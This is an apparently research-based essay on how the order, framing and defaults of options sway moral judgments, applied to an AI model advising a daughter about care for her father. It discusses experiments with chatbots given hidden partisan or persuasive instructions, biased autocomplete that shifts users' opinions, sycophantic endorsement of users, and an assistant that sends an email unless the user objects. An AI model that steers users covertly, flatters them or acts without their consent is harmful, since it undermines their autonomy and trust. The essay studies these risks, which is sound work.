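Psychologists have studied the effects of order mostly with trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. People are much more willing to accept diverting the trolley than pushing the man.

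Judging the footbridge case first makes people less willing to accept diverting the trolley in the switch case. In an experiment by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues, 94% found diverting it acceptable when they judged the switch case first, and 78% when they judged it second. The share who accepted pushing the man in the footbridge case hardly depended on the order (46% and 48%). In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) noticed this one-way pattern in several earlier experiments and designed their own to test it.

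Fifty participants judged a chain of five cases running from the switch to the footbridge, with half starting at each end. Of the 25 who saw the switch case first, 17 approved of diverting the trolley, compared with 8 of the 25 who saw it last. The average rating for pushing the man was 2.16 out of 6 in both orders.

Disapproval persisted from case to case far more often than approval did. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, only 3 had changed to approval by the end of the chain. Of the 17 who began by approving of the switch, 11 disapproved by the time they reached the footbridge.

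Wiegmann and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that people who forbid something tend to look for a justification, such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which also applies to the switch case. People who permit something seldom feel the need for a reason, so they have no principle to apply to later cases. The second is that the push may provoke an emotional reaction strong enough that earlier cases don't change the verdict, while the switch provokes a weaker one that an earlier verdict can override. Both could be true, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate them. Wiegmann and colleagues also suspect that the intermediate cases made the effect unusually strong, because no single step looked big enough to justify a different answer.

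The reverse effect exists but is small. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger sample, participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The switch scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second (d = 0.62). The push scored 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second (d = 0.18). Groups of 25 are far too small to detect an effect of that size.

Comparing cases is a sensible way to work out what one thinks, so a changed judgment isn't necessarily a mistake here. Someone who has just rejected the push may notice that the switch also kills an innocent person. But by the end, both groups have read the same cases, so a difference in information can't explain why they still disagree. Part of the disagreement may come from the procedure, at least in Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, where the computer didn't let people go back and some who started with the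 switch may have wanted to revise their first answer.

### Expertise and reflection

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found order effects of similar size in philosophers, other academics and non-academics, even though philosophers have a professional interest in judging such cases consistently and many know the trolley problem well. One pair of cases contrasted taking a life vest from someone with failing to hand one over. According to percentages Demaree-Cotton extracted from the study, order changed the share who rated the two equally by 11 percentage points among non-academics, 19 among academics outside philosophy, 13 among philosophers and 21 among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics.

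Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study, published in 2015, gave philosophers a better chance to show that expertise reduces the effect of wording. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On the first disease-type problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the wording mentioned deaths and 32% when it mentioned lives saved. The figures for the others were 83% and 43%. The gap was 47 points for philosophers and 40 for everyone else, a difference that chance could easily explain. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these very problems, or who said they already had a stable opinion, were no less influenced by the wording.

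Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question. The instructions told them to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe the case. They took about twice as long as the other participants over the trolley problems (a median of 98 seconds against 49 on the first one), but the effects of framing and order were no smaller. This suggests that an assistant may not reduce these effects by merely telling users to think carefully. An assistant that supplies alternative descriptions might still help, because these participants had to come up with their own.

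The results on general principles are less consistent. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases changed how many philosophers agreed that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect, with 62% agreeing in one order and 46% in the other. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction.

A later experiment suggests that expertise may reduce some framing effects. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing still clearly affected the philosophers' answers to a version of the disease problem. But in a question about diverting a shark, whether the wording mentioned the five swimmers who would live or the fisherman who would die had a statistically significant effect only on the laypeople. The researchers acknowledge that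 this result might not survive a correction for testing several effects at once, and the overall difference between the groups was not significant.

### From questionnaires to conversations

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested the classic problems in chatbot conversations. Their 1,648 participants talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, which began with an unrelated topic such as music or banking. In the simple version, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the complex version, it described a series of artists whose fees and numbers of shows depended on those of earlier artists, and asked the person to compare the artists and remember one for later. In both versions, the chatbot then posed one of six problems, three on framing (548 people) and three on status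 quo bias (1,100 people).

Only one of the six problems was clearly a moral one. In it, a hundred people are trapped in a tunnel, and a transport official can either save 25 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving all of them. Half of the participants read the options described in terms of lives saved, and half in terms of deaths. Pilli and Nallur report the effect as Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two percentages. It was 0.205 after the simple conversation, a difference that could be due to chance, and 0.730 after the complex one. If participants were split about evenly between the options, these values would correspond to gaps of about 10 and 36 percentage points.

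Pilli and Nallur conclude that a demanding conversation makes people more susceptible to some kinds of framing, but the evidence is weaker than their figures suggest. Their confidence intervals for the tunnel problem would be right for about 180 people per group, but only 177 people answered it across all four groups. With about 44 people per group, the framing effect after the complex conversation is still clear, but the difference in framing effect between the two conversations is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08).

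Status quo bias didn't depend on how demanding the conversation was. People favored the existing arrangement when dividing a road-safety budget and when weighing a job offer, but not when investing an inheritance. In an earlier experiment with 756 participants, reported in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (Pilli and Nallur, 2025), results also agreed with previous research for two of three status quo problems when participants had first done a simple task.

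These biases evidently persist in a chat window. But the chatbot only posed set problems. It gave no advice, and users didn't ask it about their own lives. Demaree-Cotton cites research on non-moral choices in which framing had less effect on people with strong attitudes or a personal stake. The daughter has a personal stake, so the wording may influence her less than it would a stranger. But she is also undecided, and a small push matters most to people near the midpoint. Her question about falls is more like a doctor's choice between quoting a survival rate and a mortality rate than like a trolley problem.

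An assistant's framing could also have a larger effect across all its users than within any one conversation. When different advisers frame a question differently, some of the resulting errors cancel out. But an assistant that habitually describes care homes in terms of safety would push in the same direction every user whose judgment depends on the frame. Assistants can introduce such a frame even when it isn't in the user's material, as they do in some summaries.

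The trolley experiments suggest a risk in beginning an answer with an analogy. If an assistant first asks the daughter to imagine forcing a healthy man out of his house, she will probably call that wrong, and the verdict may carry over to her father, whose situation is different. If she would otherwise oppose the move, an analogy she finds acceptable should affect her judgment less. None of these experiments tested analogies in an assistant's advice, so this is only a prediction.

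Wiegmann and colleagues distinguish the order of separate cases from the order of information within one case. An assistant that lists staying at home before the care home is setting the order within one case, which the trolley experiments don't address. Research on legal decisions and on children's moral reasoning has found that sometimes the first piece of information carries more weight and sometimes the last does, so it is hard to predict which place on the list would favor an option.

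None of the experiments described here randomized the order of options in an assistant's moral advice. To test for order effects, an experiment could give people the same answer with the options rearranged, so that each appeared in each position equally often. Each description would have to make sense on its own, since a phrase like "a cheaper alternative" depends on what came before. Participants would rate the options before and after reading and then choose one, which would separate a change in moral judgment from a change in choice. Another group would read the same text as a plain leaflet, to show whether it matters that the advice comes from an assistant. The experiment would need several dilemmas, preferably including participants' own, because an order effect in one case may be absent in another.

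Researchers would need roughly 400 to 500 people for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 9 or 10 percentage points when people are evenly split between two options. With 44 people in each group, as in the tunnel problem, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 30 points.

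## Which options are offered and which is the default

A user who asks "Should I move my father into a care home or leave him where he is?" has named two options. An assistant can keep to those two or add others, such as a paid carer or a trial stay. It can also make one option easier to take than the others, perhaps by writing the email to the care home without being asked.

### Adding a compromise

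Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested the effect of adding two options to moral dilemmas. They assembled 307 two-option dilemmas. Of these, 156 were human conflicts adapted from film plots, and 151 were situations an AI system might face in settings such as hospitals, schools and businesses. They then added a compromise and a reframed option to each dilemma. The compromise had to keep a main aim of each side through a concrete rule. The reframed option changed the problem by bringing in a new principle, an overlooked person or a different time span. In the care-home case, a trial stay would be a compromise, and asking the daughter's brother to take on half of the care would be a reframed option.

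People wrote the added options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people judged each dilemma, and the most popular answer counted as the human choice. Fifteen models judged the same dilemmas, and the table gives the share in which they chose one of the two added options.

| Who chose | Added options written by people | Added options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
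| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| 15 models (average) | 41.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 alone | 45.1% | 90.2% |

The human figures partly reflect how many of the options were new. Two of the four were, so people choosing at random would have picked a new one half the time. The compromise accounts for all of the excess over half. It won about 36% of the dilemmas, while the reframed option won 25%, the share expected by chance.

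The human sample was also small, with only 31 people. Different people saw the two options and the four options, so the results can't show who would have switched. With five judges and four options, two votes could put an option ahead, although the researchers flagged cases without a clear majority for review.

The models chose the added options twice as often when GPT-5 had written them as when people had. People and GPT-5 wrote options for different dilemmas, so the dilemmas could explain some of the gap. But people chose the added options about equally often in both sets, so a difference between the dilemmas could contribute to the gap only if it affected models and not people.

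Another possibility is that models favor text that resembles their own. GPT-5 had written or polished the original two options in every dilemma. In the first set, the two added options were in a human style, which may be why models passed over them. In the second set, all four options came from GPT-5, so a preference for its style can't easily explain why models chose the added ones 82% of the time. Models seem to have favored the compromises more than people did, choosing them in 52% of these dilemmas versus 38%.

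Part of that difference may come from the instructions. Choi and colleagues asked people for the most appropriate response, but told models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. A compromise is helpful in resolving a conflict almost by definition. When they gave 12 of the models a neutral instruction, all 12 chose the added options less often. Claude Opus 4.5's rate, for example, fell from 66% to 53%. But the instructions were the same whoever had written the options, so they don't explain why the models' rate doubled.

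An assistant that writes a compromise and then recommends one of the options may therefore favor its own suggestion more than its user would.

### Do people compromise to avoid choosing?

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war it is certain to win. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and so save soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers are at risk and each civilian killed saves two of them. Participants could kill no civilians and let all 6 million soldiers die, kill 3 million civilians and save every soldier, or kill 1 or 2 million civilians and save some of the soldiers.

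Each person judged 21 scenarios with different numbers, then judged them all again after a change to which side's victims had willingly taken part in the war. Across the two rounds, 71% of people chose an intermediate option at least once. Those who did compromised in 58% of the scenarios that allowed it.

These results count against a theory, associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, that the rule against harming innocent people works like an alarm and can't be weighed against anything else. If the theory is right, killing 1 million civilians should never feel right to anyone, because it breaks the rule without saving the most lives. A trolley problem can't test this prediction because it has no intermediate option, so someone who would prefer a middle course has to give the same answer as someone who rejects all compromise.

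People might still choose the middle option to avoid taking a side. Guzmán and colleagues checked whether each person's answers contradicted one another, for example by ranking one outcome above another in one scenario and below it in the next. In the baseline round, 59% of the compromisers never contradicted themselves, while simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 contradictions.

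Consistency alone doesn't rule out evasion, because a person who always split the difference could pass the same test. Better evidence is that participants adjusted their answers to the circumstances, which someone who was only avoiding the question would have no reason to do. On average, they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. They sacrificed fewer civilians when the soldiers had volunteered, and more when the civilians had supported the war.

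### When a longer list helps

Adding a third option can change how people judge the original two. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a bystander who can let a trolley kill five people, turn it toward one other person, or turn it onto himself. She argued that if he wouldn't sacrifice himself to save the five, he has no right to sacrifice someone else, even in the usual version of the problem, where he can't turn the trolley onto himself.

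Di Nucci, in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem* (2013), tested whether considering self-sacrifice has this effect. In the usual two-option problem, 67% of people who answered it first would turn the trolley, compared with 39% of those who had just answered the version with self-sacrifice. A third group began with a three-option problem in which the extra track held a second stranger, and 56% of them would then turn the trolley in the usual version. This group had only 32 members, and the gap between 39% and 56% could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). Some of the effect may therefore come from answering any three-option problem first.

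By the time these people judged the usual problem, self-sacrifice was no longer available. An assistant might likewise mention that the daughter could give up her job and move in with her father. Even if she rules this out immediately, she may start to feel she has no right to ask him to give up his house when she won't give up her job. This would be a large effect for an option nobody expected her to take, though no experiment described here tested it in an advice conversation.

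Adding an option can also change which one is most popular without changing anyone's view of the original pair. Suppose 55 of 100 people in the daughter's position favor the care home and 45 favor staying at home. If a trial stay appears on the list and 25 of the 55 prefer it, staying at home now leads with 45, followed by the care home with 30 and the trial with 25. Nobody has changed their mind about whether staying is better than moving. (All of these figures are invented.)

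Adding an option corrects a false dilemma if the user could carry it out and it protects something that the original options would sacrifice. A trial stay may qualify because it ends on a known date, and by then the daughter will have learned how her father copes. "Give it a few more months and see" is much less useful, because she would be leaving him at home without admitting that she had decided to.

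Some compromises are worse than either extreme. As a moderate option, an assistant might suggest that the nurse who discovered the billing fraud speak privately to her supervisor. If the supervisor is involved, the nurse could lose the evidence and her anonymity. In the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, people and models rarely chose the added options, perhaps because compromises seem less appealing when someone could get hurt.

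Options can also sound better than they are. Choi and colleagues had 61 people compare pairs of added options written by humans and by three models. GPT-5's reframed options won 68% of their comparisons on overall preference and the human ones won 24%, but the two were almost level on feasibility, at 44% and 43%. An assistant can evidently write a third option that is more attractive than one a person would have thought of, but no easier to carry out.

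Finally, the added options can favor certain values. In the study, another model labeled the values behind each choice. Freedom's share of the values behind the models' choices fell by 4 to 8 percentage points after new options were added to the film-based dilemmas, but its share for people's choices fell by only about 1 point. A list of prudent compromises could leave the daughter with several ways to keep her father safe and only one that respects his wish to take risks.

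### Three reasons people keep a default

Researchers usually give three reasons why people stick with a default. Changing it takes effort. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever set it. And if they already think of the default as theirs, giving it up feels like a loss.

Only some of these change moral judgment. If the daughter never gets around to phoning the care home, her father stays where he is because of the effort involved, even if she thinks he should move. If she takes the default as advice, she may change her mind about what is right, which is reasonable if the adviser knows something she doesn't. A feeling of loss may change her judgment too, but it gives her no new information about her father.

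The best-known example is organ donation. Some countries presume that people consent to donate unless they object, while others require them to sign up. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries and found registration nearly 60 percentage points higher under presumed consent. But presumed consent registers everyone who does nothing, including people who have never thought about the question, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people consider donation right.

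Later researchers have doubted whether presumed consent raises actual donations by nearly as much. A registration doesn't guarantee a transplant, because few people die in circumstances that allow one, hospitals need trained staff to act in time, and doctors often consult the family even where the law presumes consent. Relatives who can't tell whether the dead person agreed or just never objected may well refuse. The countries also differ in ways other than their laws, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than a randomized trial would.

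### Ticked boxes in advance directives

Randomized trials have tested defaults in advance directives, forms that record what care a patient would want if they could no longer decide. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013), 132 patients with incurable chest diseases each received a real form, and 95 completed and returned it. One version already had a tick beside comfort care, which puts relief of suffering first. Another had a tick beside extending life, and a third had no ticks. Patients could change a ticked choice by crossing it out and initialing another.

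A larger trial by the same group, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), assigned the three kinds of form to 515 seriously ill patients, most of whom had cancer. The table shows how many chose comfort care in each trial. The "all patients" rows count anyone who didn't return a completed form as not choosing comfort care.

| Trial and patients counted | Comfort care ticked | Nothing ticked | Life extension ticked |
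|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, returned the form | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| 2013, all patients | 50% | 47% | 31% |
| 2020, returned the form | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |
| 2020, all patients | 33.9% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

The most reliable comparison is between the two opposite defaults. In the 2020 trial, results under these defaults differed by 26 percentage points among patients who returned the form and by 12 points among all patients.

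It is less clear how much more often patients choose comfort care when it is already ticked than when the form is blank. The 2013 percentages imply that 20 patients chose it in each group. The share was 77% with the ticked form and 61% with the blank one mainly because about 26 patients returned the ticked form and 33 returned the blank one. In the 2020 trial, the gap among patients who returned the form was 14 percentage points, a borderline result that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06).

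The order of the options may have contributed to the 2013 result. The ticked option always came first, and the blank form listed comfort care first, so the form with life extension ticked differed from the blank one in both the tick and the order.

The effort of changing the default seems too small to explain the results, since a patient who had read the form only had to cross out one line and initial another. Patients also had less reason to see the default as a recommendation, because Halpern and colleagues had told them beforehand that chance would determine which form they got. Some may have taken the tick as medical advice anyway. The researchers suggest that many patients had no settled preference and formed one while filling in the form, which would allow the default to influence them.

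After patients returned their forms in 2013, an investigator phoned to explain the defaults, read their choices back to them and offered to change them. None of the patients changed a decision about care. They may have been content with their choices, but a change would have required a new form and two more witnesses, so effort could have mattered more at this stage than it did at first. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which telling people about a nudge (a change in how options are presented, meant to steer people without removing any options) didn't affect how well it worked. The nudge's effect did depend on whether people already wanted the option.

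Defaults also influenced cancer patients in China, who chose comfort care less often to begin with. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, 33% chose comfort care when it was already ticked on the form, compared with 16% on the matching form with nothing ticked. For life extension, the figures were 66% and 37%.

All of these patients were deciding about their own care, which is a choice about values but not necessarily a moral judgment. It is also uncertain how much the forms changed what happened to them. In the 2020 trial, the groups didn't differ in quality of life, place of death or hospital admissions, and neither default reduced patients' days out of hospital.

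### How much of the effect survives

In 2022, researchers began to dispute whether choice architecture works in general. Mertens and colleagues had combined more than 200 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average effect size (d) of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. For a choice that splits people evenly, 0.43 would mean a gap of about 17 percentage points between the treatment and control groups. Defaults had a larger average effect, 0.62.

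In a reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data by combining several corrections for missing studies, giving more weight to the corrections that fit the data best. The average effect fell to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a decision, the category that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. The evidence was inconclusive about whether this average was above zero. Another reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), used three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

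Maier and colleagues acknowledge that some nudges might work despite an average effect near zero, since the results varied a lot in almost every category. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to averaging such different experiments. The largest effect on food choices in the meta-analysis (d = 3.08) came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more. Barbara Rolls, who ran the study, told Simmons and his colleagues that it hadn't involved a nudge. Averaging this result with one about vegetarian menus would not help predict what a default will do.

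The corrections also depend on assumptions. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that two of the correction methods assume that the true effects form a bell curve. If that curve is centered near zero, about half of the true effects must be negative. Since 91% of the published effects are positive, this would mean that researchers left many negative results unpublished. But the same data would appear if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired.

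Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 for the positive results, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This figure can't be compared directly with the corrected averages for all nudges, because leaving out the negative results guarantees a higher average.

*Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison in which nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in studies published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in 126 trials run by government "nudge units". The smaller effect was still clearly above zero. Publication bias affects nudge-unit trials less when researchers can obtain the full record of them.

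The evidence for defaults is stronger than for most nudges. Szaszi and colleagues warn against expecting large, consistent effects from nudges, but they make an exception for defaults. The advance directive trials also found differences between opposite defaults in a randomized comparison, so their evidence does not depend on averaging unrelated studies. The figure of 0.62 is probably too high because it is not corrected for publication bias. The corrected figures of 0.12 and 0.23 are poor substitutes because they also cover changes to portion sizes and the range of options. A designer can reasonably expect a default to influence undecided people, but cannot assume a standard effect size.

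The case is weaker for moral choices. The closest category in the meta-analysis is prosocial behavior, meaning actions that benefit others. Its average effect fell from 0.32 to between 0.00 and 0.05 after correction.

### Defaults in a chat

The default on a form takes effect unless the patient changes it. In an ordinary chat, nothing happens when the user closes the window, so the default is whatever she was already doing. For the daughter, this means leaving her father at home, and an assistant with its own status quo bias could reinforce that default.

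An assistant can also create a default by describing an option as usual. "Many families at this stage join a waiting list" sounds like a recommendation, even though it doesn't make joining any easier. It may also be useful, because an option that many families manage is probably practical. But it is weaker evidence about what this father is owed. The assistant may also say "many" without having any actual count.

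A finished draft is closer to a ticked box. Suppose the answer ends with an email to the care home that needs only the father's name and date of birth. The daughter could ask for a different draft in one sentence, so the difference in effort is small, as it was for the patients who could cross out a tick. But she may take the assistant's choice to write to the care home, rather than to an agency that supplies carers, as a recommendation. Once she has corrected a few details, the plan may also start to feel like her own. A draft could therefore influence her for all three reasons that people keep a default. Offering a draft for each option would remove most of the difference in effort, but she might still take the first one as the recommendation.

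Some assistants can send emails and make bookings, so a chat with them can have a default in the full sense, an option that takes effect unless the user objects. If the assistant writes "I'll send this tomorrow morning unless you tell me not to," and the daughter doesn't check her messages, her father could be on a waiting list by noon. As with presumed consent to organ donation, the outcome would show very little about what she thought was right.

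## Which values the answer stresses and whose account it accepts

Two answers can list the same options in the same order, with no default, and still steer the daughter toward different choices through their emphasis frames. One might stress her father's right to take risks and the other his safety. An assistant can also take its emphasis from the user. If the daughter writes that her brother has left all the caring to her and the assistant takes her word for it, the assistant has accepted one side of a family dispute without hearing the other.

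### One defense budget, three chatbots

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans how much the country should spend on defense, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (cut spending substantially) to 8 (raise it substantially). The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for cuts, one that argued for an increase or a neutral one. The researchers say that all three chatbots gave the same accurate facts and differed only in framing, and conclude that framing alone can change people's preferences.

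Average support for defense spending fell by 0.44 points after conversations with the chatbot that argued for cuts, fell by 0.25 after those with the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 after those with the one that argued for an increase. The 0.43-point difference between the neutral chatbot and the one that argued for an increase is unlikely to be due to chance (d ≈ 0.4, p = 0.009). The 0.19-point difference between the neutral chatbot and the one that argued for cuts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). More than half of the fall after the argument for cuts may therefore have come from just discussing the budget.

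Even the clearer result is hard to attribute to framing because of the instructions the chatbots received. Wise and colleagues told one chatbot to "persuasively convince" the user to cut the budget and the other to do the same for an increase. They also told both to draw on fiscal conservatism, the first by stressing lower deficits and the second by supporting essential spending and warning against excessive cuts. The experiment therefore varied the conclusion and kept the named value the same, while a test of value frames needs nearly the reverse. A cleaner test would use two chatbots that took no side on the budget, one talking mostly about security and the other mostly about schools.

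The conversations also differed in content. The chatbot that argued for cuts talked about moving money to education and health care, while the opposing chatbot brought up jobs and new technology. One liberal participant moved from 3 to 6 on the scale and mentioned innovation, jobs and the security of trade routes. If these points were new to that person, the change may have been a reasonable response to information.

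Wise and colleagues recruited 514 people but left out 178, more than a third, who lost their connection, sent too few messages or didn't finish the survey. If people who disliked being argued with were more likely to quit, those who stayed would be easier to persuade than the average recruit. In the final groups, 99 people had talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 115 to the one that argued for an increase and 122 to the neutral one. Random assignment could produce differences of this size, but so could some people leaving because a chatbot annoyed them.

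### Whether the arguments backfired

A backfire effect occurs when an attempt to persuade people pushes them the other way. Wise and colleagues report this effect among conservatives who heard the case for cuts and liberals who heard the case for an increase, but their counts give little support for it in either group.

| Participants and chatbot | Raised their rating | Kept it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
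| Conservatives, argument for cuts | 12 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 8 of 35 |
| Conservatives, neutral | 9 of 35 | 20 of 35 | 6 of 35 |
| Liberals, argument for an increase | 23 of 62 | 32 of 62 | 7 of 62 |
| Liberals, neutral | 9 of 68 | 50 of 68 | 9 of 68 |

Among conservatives, twelve people raised their rating after the argument for cuts and nine did so after a neutral conversation, so the supposed backfire is a difference of three people.

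The claim about liberals is based on the 32 who kept their rating. Many liberals had started near the bottom of the scale, so they could not lower their rating much. After the argument for an increase, 37% raised their rating and 11% lowered it, compared with 13% each after the neutral chatbot. These figures are better evidence that a chatbot can persuade people across political lines than that it drives them away.

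Wise and colleagues also compared participants' written explanations before and after the chat and found that some had become more emphatic. But they report no cases of backfire with the neutral chatbot and then describe one in detail, so their coding of these explanations may not be reliable.

### Arguing from the listener's own values

Wise and colleagues attribute the resistance they observed to a clash between the chatbot's values and the user's. One way to avoid this clash is moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from the listener's values instead of the speaker's. For example, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that American conservatives became more favorable to environmental protection when the argument was about keeping nature pure rather than preventing harm.

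People can accept every fact in an argument and still reject it because it appeals to a value they don't rank highly. With moral reframing, they can keep their ranking and need only accept that a value they already hold has a consequence they hadn't noticed. The reframed argument may also be new to them, since people on their own side seldom make it, and it doesn't identify the speaker as an opponent.

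Suppose the daughter says that her father's independence matters most to her. An assistant that leans toward the care home could reply that he would be more independent there, because he could walk to meals and see friends without waiting for her to drive him. This might be true, and she might have overlooked it. But staying at home would also preserve his independence, because he would keep his own kitchen and his own hours. If the answer mentions only the walk to meals, she may conclude that independence favors the care home when it supports both options.

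An assistant can often match its arguments to a user's values because users often reveal those values in the question. The experiment on defense spending is a rough test of whether this match is what persuades people. Both persuasive chatbots were told to use fiscal conservatism, so if matching values persuades people, they should have worked better on conservatives. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the argument for an increase added 23 percentage points to the share of conservatives who raised their rating and 24 points to the share of liberals who did. The argument for cuts added 6 points to the share of conservatives who lowered their rating and 22 points to the share of liberals who did.

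This isn't strong evidence against moral reframing. The groups were small, and the case for cuts relied heavily on schools and health care, which many liberals already wanted to fund. Listeners can also draw a conclusion from an argument that its author didn't intend. One conservative agreed with the chatbot about wasteful spending, wanted the savings to go toward stopping illegal immigration, and ended up favoring more money for defense.

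### Partisan advice on a city budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, play the mayor of a city. Each participant divided leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, discussed the plan with a chatbot and submitted a final version. The chatbot had hidden instructions to answer as a "radical right" Republican, a "radical left" Democrat or a neutral citizen.

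Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7. They gave 5.5 points more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot gave 5.0 points more to education and 3.4 more to welfare, and took most of this from public safety, which they cut by 6.6. The changes to education were clearly different from those in the neutral group for both parties, but some of the other changes were not.

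Fisher and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques and frames in the conversations. The chatbots used broadly similar techniques, such as appeals to values and repetition, but the conservative one stressed "the safety of our citizens" and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one stressed fairness and an equitable society. This suggests that a partisan model can influence users through the values it stresses, though the difference in techniques narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), so technique may have mattered too.

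The hidden instructions also told each partisan chatbot which services to favor for funding, and its task was to give advice on the mayor's plan. Explicit recommendations can influence people by themselves, so participants may have followed the advice without being moved by the values. Neither this experiment nor the one on defense spending separates the effect of stressing a value from the effect of stating a conclusion.

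Both experiments suggest that a neutral chatbot can change opinions. In another task, Fisher and colleagues had participants ask a chatbot about obscure policies. On policies that liberals tend to support, the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in the liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot had no further effect. An instruction to be neutral keeps a chatbot from openly taking sides, but its answers still include some facts and leave out others.

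About 54% of the people who talked to a partisan chatbot recognized its bias, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognizing it protected them. The comparison is weak because participants weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, and people who spot a conservative slant may differ in many ways from people who don't. The groups were also too small to reveal a modest benefit. Experiments on writing assistants provide a better test because the researchers warned some participants.

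### When the assistant finishes the sentence

A writing assistant suggests how a sentence might continue, and the user can accept the suggestion or type something else. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. Independent judges found that the assistant's opinion affected the posts, and it also shifted the writers' answers to a later survey. Fisher and colleagues cite an effect of d = 0.5 on the views people expressed.

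Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues later tested the same idea on moral and political questions, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Their preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, covers two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants' attitudes moved toward the position the suggestions favored, and most didn't realize that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. The published version appeared in 2026. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale.

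The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterward. "Nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American. The paper more cautiously reports that the messages "failed to significantly reduce" the shift, according to a passage quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. A warning might have a benefit too small for the experiments to detect, but people who had been warned still changed their minds, so disclosure may not solve the problem of framing.

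The suggestions seem to do more than supply arguments. According to the preprint, the information in them doesn't fully explain the effect. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that they also changed opinions more than a set of ready-made arguments did. People may persuade themselves by writing the biased view in their own text, but that can't fully explain the effect either, because Scientific American reports that even participants who used none of the suggested text changed their opinions.

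*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a process that could affect these people too. Writers who get AI suggestions shift from searching their memories for ideas to evaluating and developing the ideas on the screen. Someone who rejects a suggestion has still thought about its subject instead of one they might have come up with themselves.

The daughter might start a message to her brother with "I think Dad should" and see the assistant suggest "be somewhere safe." If she replaces this with "stay at home if we can make it safe," she has rejected the assistant's conclusion but accepted safety as the standard her father's home has to meet. Without the suggestion, she might have written about his garden or his neighbors.

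### How often models side with the user

Researchers chose the slant in these experiments, but users who describe a dispute often supply it themselves by telling only one side. The assistant can't interview anyone else, so it can either accept the account, as sycophantic assistants tend to do, or point out what might be missing.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared how often 11 models and people endorsed a user's conduct. They report that the models did so "49% more often than humans". This appears to be a difference in percentage points, because it matches the average gap across their three collections of messages:

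- On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48 points higher.
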